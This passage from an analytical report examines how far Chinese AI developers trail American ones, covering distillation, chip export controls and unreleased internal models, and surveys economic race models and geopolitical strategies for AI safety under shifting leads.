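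Open weights save a follower even more work by letting it build directly on a finished model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so banning American companies from publishing weights would mostly hurt American developers and their customers.

Followers can also hire people who know what worked, as Tencent did with Yao Shunyu, or gain from thefts like Linwei Ding's at Google. Nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen the weights of an American frontier model, but a thief would try to leave no trace. A stolen copy would immediately close the gap for that model, although the thief would still need to learn how to make the next one.

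Independent discovery is harder to prevent. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained the model. The release still showed other companies that such a model was possible and what kind of research to pursue. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing its method. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check, such as those in mathematics and coding.

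OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data contained some. Both companies could be partly right, since o1 hid its full reasoning from users and DeepSeek would have needed its own way to produce similar reasoning.

| Route | What the leading country's government can do |
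|---|---|
| Papers | Restrict publicly funded research, at a cost to its own researchers. Companies already keep much of their work secret |
| Open weights | Stop its own companies from publishing, but not foreign ones |
| Distillation | Help companies identify and block suspicious accounts, and punish the firms behind them |
| Hiring | Make it easier for foreign researchers to stay |
| Theft | Set security standards, investigate spies and prosecute thieves |
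| Independent discovery | Very little, except by limiting the chips available for experiments |

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively and maliciously distilling American models, The Korea Times reports. In February, Anthropic had said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

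This is a lot of copying, but it supplies only a small part of the data a model needs. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. So distillation can't replace the basic training. It could matter much more at the later stage, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools from a smaller number of good examples.

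Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips, but doesn't think the estimate is very good. Distillation could explain the faster improvement, as could tuning models to the benchmarks or the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead.

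The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. One possible reason is that American companies' filters block many requests for working exploits, so a developer copying their models gets few examples to learn from. If so, distillation closes the gap least in hacking, one of the areas where a lead matters most for national security.

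American companies' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but it is much less clear that such distillation is illegal. Distillation is also hard to detect, because someone collecting training data can look like an ordinary heavy user. Cutting off foreigners altogether would make it much harder. The American government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens in June 2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Foreign customers who lost access therefore had a cheap alternative almost at once.

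### What chip controls do

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It later extended the restrictions to the fast memory that AI chips need. The aim is to limit the total computing power available to Chinese developers. With fewer chips, a company must train smaller models or train more slowly, and it has less capacity for experiments and serving customers.

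The controls are looser for some chips than they were in 2025. Since January 2026 American officials have considered sales to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 units and its memory speed is under a set limit. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 units, can qualify, but its newer B200, at about 36,000, can't. But the November rule on remote access tightened the controls by limiting what Chinese companies can rent abroad. Smuggling weakens both rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

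Epoch AI's later data on open-weight models show how much a follower can do with less computing. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took roughly an eleventh as much computing to train as GPT-5, from the previous August, yet scored within two points of it. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and neither figure includes failed experiments. Still, the comparison suggests that chip controls do more to stop China from building the best new models than from matching last year's, because followers can use better methods and avoid some of the leader's mistakes.

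Supporters of export controls can quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Ahmed also lists the controls among the reasons Chinese developers may fall further behind.

Opponents argue that the export controls give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but some evidence supports his view. According to a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5*, Zhipu built that model on Chinese hardware. When GLM-5 came out, it was about nine points behind the best American model on Epoch's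 index, close to the usual gap for a leading open-weight model.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes. If it can, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. If Huawei has chips left over, each Nvidia sale may replace a Huawei sale and leave the company with less money for research. Chinese factories still struggle to make enough chips, so for now the controls probably slow China's AI developers while encouraging its chipmakers. The case for selling will get stronger as Chinese production grows.

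The lag between the two countries isn't enough to settle the dispute over the controls. The controls began in October 2022 and Epoch's data begin in January 2023, so the data don't show how large the lag was beforehand. If Chinese models are seven months behind with the controls, they might have been two months behind without them, or six.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Selected partners got the model on 7 April. Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, became available to ordinary customers in June. Anthropic could therefore use a model of roughly this ability about three and a half months before the public could.

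Let $h_L$ be the time the leader uses a model internally before releasing it, and $h_F$ the same for the follower. The lag between their internal models is

$$\text{internal lag} = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_F$$

If the public lag is five months, and the leader waits 3.5 months before releasing a model while the follower waits one, the internal lag is 7.5 months. If both wait equally long, the internal lag equals the public one. Chinese companies also delay releases sometimes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cyber risk. American companies probably wait longer on average, partly because they do more safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the gap.

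The estimated lag is longer when projected forward than when measured from past models. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, with a range of late December 2026 to June 2027. March would be 11 months after Anthropic gave the model to its partners and more than a year after Anthropic's own staff could use it. The projection assumes that Chinese models keep improving at the same rate.

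Governments can see some AI capabilities that the public can't. CAISI included Mythos Preview in its July tests, with some safeguards turned off to measure its full ability. It has no such access to unreleased Chinese models, so even American officials have only a partial view of the most advanced American models, and know little about the most advanced Chinese ones, when they compare the two countries.

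Chinese developers can't query a model that is kept private, so they can't distil it, but they can still hire someone who worked on it or try to steal its weights.

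## What race models say about a shrinking lead

As a lead shrinks, a developer has less time to test a dangerous model before releasing it. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem with race models, mathematical games whose players can trade safety for speed. The best-known model supports the fear that a shrinking lead is dangerous, but in some later ones a wider lead has little value or is even harmful.

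### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

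Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity, so it doesn't mind who wins when $e = 0$ and thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - D$. Winning is then worth about $s - D$ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The follower will undercut the leader if

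$$s - D > (1-e)s, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

So the leader can maintain a safety level of at most $D/e$, or 1 if $D/e$ is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula without writing out the inequality. The leader could also get stuck at a lower level, but only if the follower cut its own safety so far that it risked winning a race it would rather lose.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can choose safety of up to 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win with safety of nearly 0.5, which it would prefer to the expected payoff of 0.32 from losing.

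| Case | Lead ($D$) | Enmity ($e$) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Follower gains 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Follower gains 0.1 and leader loses 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Friendlier follower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The third row could describe an experienced researcher leaving the leader to work for the follower. Distillation is more like the second row, because the leader keeps what it had.

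The last row shows why it matters who gains abroad. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works if enmity differs between followers. The leader then has to deter each follower, so the one with the smallest $D/e$ sets the limit on the leader's safety. Suppose an ally with enmity of 0.2 is 0.2 behind, and a rival with enmity of 0.6 is 0.3 behind. The rival sets the limit, at 0.5. The ally could close half its gap without lowering that limit, but any progress by the rival would lower it.

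Only the follower's enmity appears in the formula, so the leader's safety depends heavily on how much the follower fears the leader's victory, but not on how much the leader would hate to lose. If chip restrictions widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but also raise the follower's enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45, even though the lead has grown as the restrictions' supporters wanted.

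The follower doesn't benefit from partly catching up either. At the start, the race is worth $0.4 \times 0.5$, or 0.2, to the follower. After it gains 0.1, the race is worth only 0.13, because the leader has become more reckless. To do better than at the start, the follower would have to overtake the leader and get more than 0.12 ahead. A follower that expects to fall just short of that lead has a reason to stay back, but one that expects to win will keep going.

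The unit of lead in these examples is the advantage a team gets by abandoning all its precautions. If full precautions would add ten months to development, a five-month lead would be a $D$ of 0.5, and the leader could maintain safety of 0.83 at enmity of 0.6. If they would add two years, the same lead would allow safety of only 0.35. Nobody knows how much time full precautions would add, or what the enmity between American and Chinese developers is, so the model can't be used to convert a measured lead into a probability of disaster.

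### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance decides each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that ability matters more than corner-cutting, which makes the race safer. With $\mu = 1$ and enmity of 0.6, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
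|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 17% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 48% | 72% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same level of safety, so a lead has no effect on how careful anyone is. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader takes big risks when the second team is close. Which of these last two cases is more dangerous depends on $\mu$ and on enmity.

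Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know either no team's capability, including their own, or every team's. When each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

Developers can try one another's released models anyway, so it seems too strong to conclude, from a literal reading of the result on information, that organisations that measure the American lead are making the race more dangerous. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) of how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Under such uncertainty, a wider lead may not help, because a leader that doesn't know it is ahead has no reason to relax.

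### Races in which developers can wait

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. People who favour racing often make a similar assumption by describing the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and disputes this argument, partly on the grounds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

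Real developers can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh describe a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which developers of a risky technology can learn more by waiting. A wider lead could be more useful in such a race because it gives the leader time to learn, but only if the leader chooses to use the time that way.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is no danger unless the best AI gets ahead of it. While it is ahead, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its competitor's does.

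Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to let AI capabilities get ahead of safety. They race if the danger is low. When it is high, a firm does better not to race, even against a competitor that always does. At levels in between, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The contest is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. Fudenberg and Koh model companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

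In this model, restraint begins with the leader slowing to the pace of safety research and giving up its lead. The follower races until it catches up, and then both move at the safe pace.

Fudenberg and Koh give no general result on the size of the lead, but their formulas allow a check. In one of their examples, safety advances at half the top development speed and the danger is in the middle range. If the danger is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety, a leader that starts exactly at the safe limit gets these payoffs per unit of its current profit:

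| Lead | Slow down and let the follower catch up | Race forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 |

The leader prefers to wait if its lead is below about 0.29 and to race if its lead is above that. Mutual restraint starts only when the follower catches up, so a larger lead delays the reward for slowing down. In this middle range, a wider lead makes the leader less cautious, the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

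The two models reach different results because they assume the leader wants different things. In the older one, winning narrowly is as good as winning easily, so the leader uses any spare lead for safety. In the newer one, each extra bit of lead brings more profit, so the leader has a reason to protect it. A government that values its margin over a rival for its own sake is more like the leader in the newer model, and it may not use a wider lead to be careful.

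The models' results on secrecy also differ. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. In the example above, restraint survives only if others discover hidden work before it produces a lead of about 0.3. Anthropic used Mythos-level models for three and a half months before the public had them, which created a delay of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten such delays.

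Knowing that a competitor is close is more useful in a longer race than in one with a single decision, where it only helps a team decide when to gamble. In a longer race, the team can also make its own restraint depend on the competitor's.

### Competing for a prize while sharing the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies why laboratories might race even when they all fear a catastrophe. A laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier and a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But it considers only part of the extra danger, because its competitors would bear some of the losses from a catastrophe.

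Gan applies this to a period that starts when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, finishing first brings no advantage | 55 months | 12% |
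| A common rule that slows every laboratory | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at that speed. Comparisons between the figures are more useful than the figures themselves, though the comparisons also depend on these assumptions.

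The laboratories in the paper's model are identical, so it doesn't show what a wider lead would do. A rough calculation with the paper's formula for the prize suggests that the effect would be small. If one of three laboratories were a year ahead, its competitive gain from finishing another month earlier would be about 16% lower than if all three were level. With a five-month lead, it would be about 3% lower. The followers' gain would fall too, but by less. The calculation leaves out any change in how dangerous each laboratory's work is.

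Publishing research can slow this race. Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published its findings on how to improve AI, all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two equally capable teams take no precautions, because either can get ahead by cutting corners. Having no leader is therefore dangerous only if somebody can still get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of Gan's condition, since developers keep some research private and publish late. Gan also leaves foreign rivals out of this part of the analysis, and they could use the published findings to speed up.

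### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half.

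Unsafe also paid more in each round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

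A few Unsafe choices could be profitable even in the riskiest group. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could win by choosing Unsafe once, which carried a 10% chance of a setback. That player would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 if both players always chose Safe and tied.

The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the share was 64%.

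The result in the title comes from a post hoc analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and it was not significant ($p = 0.113$) in a version of the analysis that ignored participants' first choices. When participants had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were instead more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that looked for a single effect of position across all situations found no tendency for those behind to take more risks.

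Participants responded more clearly to what their opponent had just done. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round than if both had chosen Safe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that restraint depends on what each side expects of the other, though the analysis can't prove that one choice caused the next.

The experiment is also a poor test of a race that could end in a shared disaster, because only winners could suffer a setback. A participant who was far behind and expected to lose risked almost nothing by choosing Unsafe. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model that Han helped write, also puts the risk on the developer that skips safety precautions. A government that feared a worldwide catastrophe would have more reason for caution, even when losing. People playing for a few pounds may also behave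 differently from executives or ministers.

### One winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only one team wins, and the followers' enmity determines how bad losing is for them. If they can expect a good share of the benefits even when they lose, their enmity is lower and the leader can take more safety precautions.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to give away part of the prize if it wins. Let $\tau$ be the share given away and $w$ the enmity that firms feel towards the causes that receive it. Enmity between the firms then falls from $e$ to

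$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.6, which lets the leader maintain a safety level of 0.33. If the firms promise half the prize to causes towards which their enmity is only 0.2, enmity between them falls to 0.33 and the leader's safety rises to 0.6. If they promise about 71% of the prize, the leader can maintain complete safety. Without a promise, the leader would have to widen its lead from 0.2 to 0.6 to get the same result.

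Governments could promise to share the benefits of AI in a similar way, but the follower would have to believe them. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. This objection is strongest when winning would bring lasting dominance, which is also when the promise matters most.

So far, AI has had several winners. Several American companies share the market, and Chinese companies have sold cheaper models despite being several months behind. If a leader could use AI to improve its AI much faster than anyone else, the assumption of a single winner would become more realistic.

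### Safety and speed

The formula for the leader's safety also assumes that every point of safety costs a full point of speed. If it costs only a fraction $q$ of a point, the follower has to cut more safety to make up the same gap, and the leader can afford

$$s = \frac{D}{qe}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.6, halving the cost of safety doubles the leader's safety from 0.33 to 0.67. Research that makes precautions quicker can therefore help as much as a wider lead, and unlike a wider lead it doesn't require the rival to fall behind.

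Some precautions may even help a company compete. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap, the ability to check it will be scarce, and companies that can vouch for their results will have an advantage. But they also expect companies to profit by releasing systems they haven't checked and leaving others to bear the risk. Their argument is theoretical and more convincing for faults that customers notice than for a danger that appears only once.

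In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and customers may reject a team if they find out that it ignored safety. Suppose a team that ignores safety is one and a half times as fast as a safe rival. It gets 60% of the market instead of the half it would get if both were safe, but it gets nothing if customers find out. Leaving aside the money it saves on precautions, the team gains from ignoring safety only if the chance of discovery is below about 17%. Audits could raise that chance without changing any team's lead.

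When safety research becomes more productive, developers may respond by going faster, which would offset some of the reduction in risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to the same research plans. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66%.

### Countries as single players

*Racing to the Precipice* defines the lead as the gap between the two best teams. Both could be American, so the American lead over China may be the wrong figure to use in these formulas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies, and the gaps between them may be smaller than the American lead over China.

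If the second American company is 0.05 behind the first and has enmity of 0.2, it limits the leader's safety to 0.25. A Chinese company that is 0.3 behind and has enmity of 0.6 would allow safety of 0.5, so for now it has no effect on the leader. It could narrow its gap to 0.15 before the leader became any less careful. On these numbers, the danger would come from the second American company rather than from the shrinking national lead.

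The national lead would matter more if the government made all American companies follow the same safety rules. Without competition at home, the leader could raise its safety from 0.25 to as much as 0.5, though any further Chinese progress would lower that limit. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, since Gan finds that its competitors would slow only part of the way.

The government could also use the lead for a delay. Gan's common rule with a 12-month limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. If the United States refused to fall behind China, a five-month lead would allow less than half of that delay, and Chinese companies could still cause a catastrophe.

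## How strategy changes as relative power shifts

The government of a leading country can help its companies press ahead, hold its rivals back, or seek limits that bind everyone. Whether each makes sense depends on how far ahead the country is, so a policy that is sound with a two-year lead may be wrong with a two-month one. The United States was about five months ahead of China in July 2026 and perhaps more by November, which puts it between a clear lead and near parity.

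Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it, and people who think it is far off have less reason to accept the more dramatic arguments on any side.

### With a clear lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument that the United States should stay well ahead of China and then "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Washington could then set up an international safety system from a position of strength. A country with a 12-month lead can spend eight months on safety and still finish first, but a country with a three-month lead would fall behind if it did the same.

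*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies several gaps in this plan. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable consequences. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Even a long lead does not guarantee that the leader will want to use it for safety. A leader that profits from its lead may prefer to protect it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

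Export restrictions work best when the leading country is far ahead in chips and the machines that make them, because its rival then has nowhere else to buy what it needs and little to withhold in return. This lead can be much larger or smaller than the lead in AI models. However, a weaker country may see such restrictions as preparation for domination, and that fear becomes more reasonable as the lead grows.

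The argument for cooperating while ahead is that the leader can give something away and keep its lead. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues suggest giving away solutions to alignment. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing alignment methods could help a rival more than that did, because a method that gets a model to do what people want often makes it a better product, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A leader that is a year ahead could accept this more easily than one that is a month ahead.

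### Near parity

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows why a frightened government might race when a rival is close. Suppose the United States could build a superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it and causing a catastrophe that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as that catastrophe, whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares only about its own survival would build, because 10% is the smaller risk.

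The 20% chance that China finishes while the United States makes its system safer depends on the size of the US lead. If China were years behind, that chance might be 5%, and waiting would be the better choice. The 10% risk from building now also depends on how the race goes, because a government in a hurry may skip the tests that would have kept the risk that low. If haste raised it to 25%, building would be the worse choice even with China close behind.

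Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10% if the alternative was losing. They recall a much stricter standard from the Second World War. Some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the American physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million.

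A government can also race by dropping its safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this makes sense only if three things are true: extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is mixed. The best American model's lead on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China. Arena percentages mean little, however. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were close to the maximum score. Better measurements since then also show an American lead of only months, so Abiri's conclusion is sounder than the evidence cited for it.

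Abiri relies heavily on environmental regulation to judge whether rules slow developers down. Research has generally found that such regulation has small effects on competitiveness, but AI may be different. Safety testing may delay American developers by about a month. A government might well accept that delay with a five-month lead, since it would lose only a fifth of it, but the same delay would erase a one-month lead. China made a similar trade-off in July 2023, when it dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance but kept its rules on content.

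#### Threatening to sabotage a rival

When two countries are close in power, each may be able to stop the other from becoming dominant. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage already discourages any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

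A country would first spy on its rival's AI project. It could then use hackers or bribed insiders to quietly sabotage the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that building the data centre underground would protect it. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the machines. To keep the threat of attack from accidentally causing a war, they want countries to agree on how retaliation would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see inside them.

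*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence as an alternative to two other strategies. It argues that a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily find the project and many of the top researchers needed for it would be Chinese nationals.

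According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. These conditions are more likely to hold when the two sides are near parity. A country with much better AI could protect its own computers and break into its rival's, so only that country could make the threat effectively. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if both sides learned to block covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable.

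The historical precedents for sabotage, which include Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, are not very reassuring. Neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both could. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with the other over what looks like harmless activity. It is also unclear when a country should strike, because AI takes over research gradually. And sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, since the researchers would still know how to start again.

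#### Agreeing to hold back

Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back so long as the other does. These are their example payoffs for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is better if

$$10p > 2p + (1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

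So a country needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will cooperate, and inspections could be far from perfect. But this result depends on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If that value is $x$, the required probability is $1/(11-x)$. It rises to 50% if $x$ is 9. If $x$ is 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman set $x$ low because they expect a country that races alone to face war, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever runs the system. A government with a clear lead may think all three less likely and set $x$ much higher. When the two sides are nearly equal, neither can be confident of winning, so both have good reason to prefer an agreement.

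They also expect such an agreement to be easier to check than most arms treaties. Arms treaties often fail because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can spot without revealing anything new, and a country could keep its military computing elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues point out that better methods may eventually let developers use ordinary hardware. Kimi K2.5 needed far less computing than GPT-5, which suggests this is a real problem.

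### When a country falls behind

A country that is behind can still have good reasons to race. It can copy much of what the leader discovers, and staying close makes it harder for the leader to turn a temporary advantage into lasting control. These reasons hold only while the gap is small enough to close. Staying close may also make the leader more reckless, as *Racing to the Precipice* describes.

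A former leader may also still control something its rival needs. Such chokepoints lose value as the rival builds substitutes, so the former leader has a reason to use them soon. It can instead offer to give up that leverage in return for rules that will protect it later. The offer is most valuable before the rival has caught up in everything. But the rules will protect the former leader only if the rival keeps to them after it becomes stronger.

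### Why a rising country's promise may not hold

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyzes this problem in general terms. The weaker side can try to buy off a temporarily stronger opponent by promising it a good share of the benefits for years to come. But once the weaker side has grown strong, it may want to break that promise. The opponent can see this coming, so it may fight while it still has the advantage, even though war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over.

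Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives a condition under which some such waste is unavoidable, even if both sides know everything relevant about each other. It holds if one side's power is due to grow in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by reaching a deal. Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 7*, a set of course notes from MIT, writes it as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

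$$\delta M_R' - M_R > B - (M_R + M_D)$$

Here $B$ is everything the two sides can divide, now and in the future. $M_D$ and $M_R$ are what the declining and rising sides can each secure today without a deal. $M_R'$ is what the rising side will be able to secure next period, and $\delta$ is what one unit next period is worth today.

Suppose $B$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 0.9. By fighting now, the declining country could secure 60 and the rising one 20, and the war would destroy the other 20, which is the bargaining surplus. If the rising country will be able to secure 40 next period, its power grows by $0.9 \times 40 - 20$, or 16. This is less than the surplus, so a deal is possible. If it will be able to secure 60, its power grows by 34, which is more than the surplus, so no deal is possible.

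With the larger shift, the declining country can expect at most 46 from peace, but it can get 60 by fighting. The 46 is made up of all of this period's benefits, worth 10, plus 40 next period, worth 36 today. A promise of more than 40 next period would not be credible, because the rising country could fight at that point and get 60.

If the rising country had gained those 40 points over four periods, at 10 points per period, its power would have grown by only 7 in the first. The trouble therefore comes from the speed of the change. A slow change can still end badly, because the condition only identifies cases where waste is certain, and peace is not guaranteed in the others.

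A country may also use sabotage or export controls to lock in an advantage, even though these, like war, involve losses for both sides. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in disputes over things that bring power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are similar, because selling them to a rival may make that rival stronger later.

So far, AI has probably not shifted power fast enough to meet the condition. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid shifts in economic power are extremely rare. Nuclear weapons also make a deal easier by making war so destructive. Suppose a war today would destroy 60 of the 100 points, leaving the declining country 30 and the rising one 10. The surplus is 60. If the rising country could secure 60 next period, its power would grow by only 44, which is less than the surplus. If AI let it secure 80, its power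 would grow by 62, which is more than the surplus, and nuclear weapons would not be enough to keep the peace.

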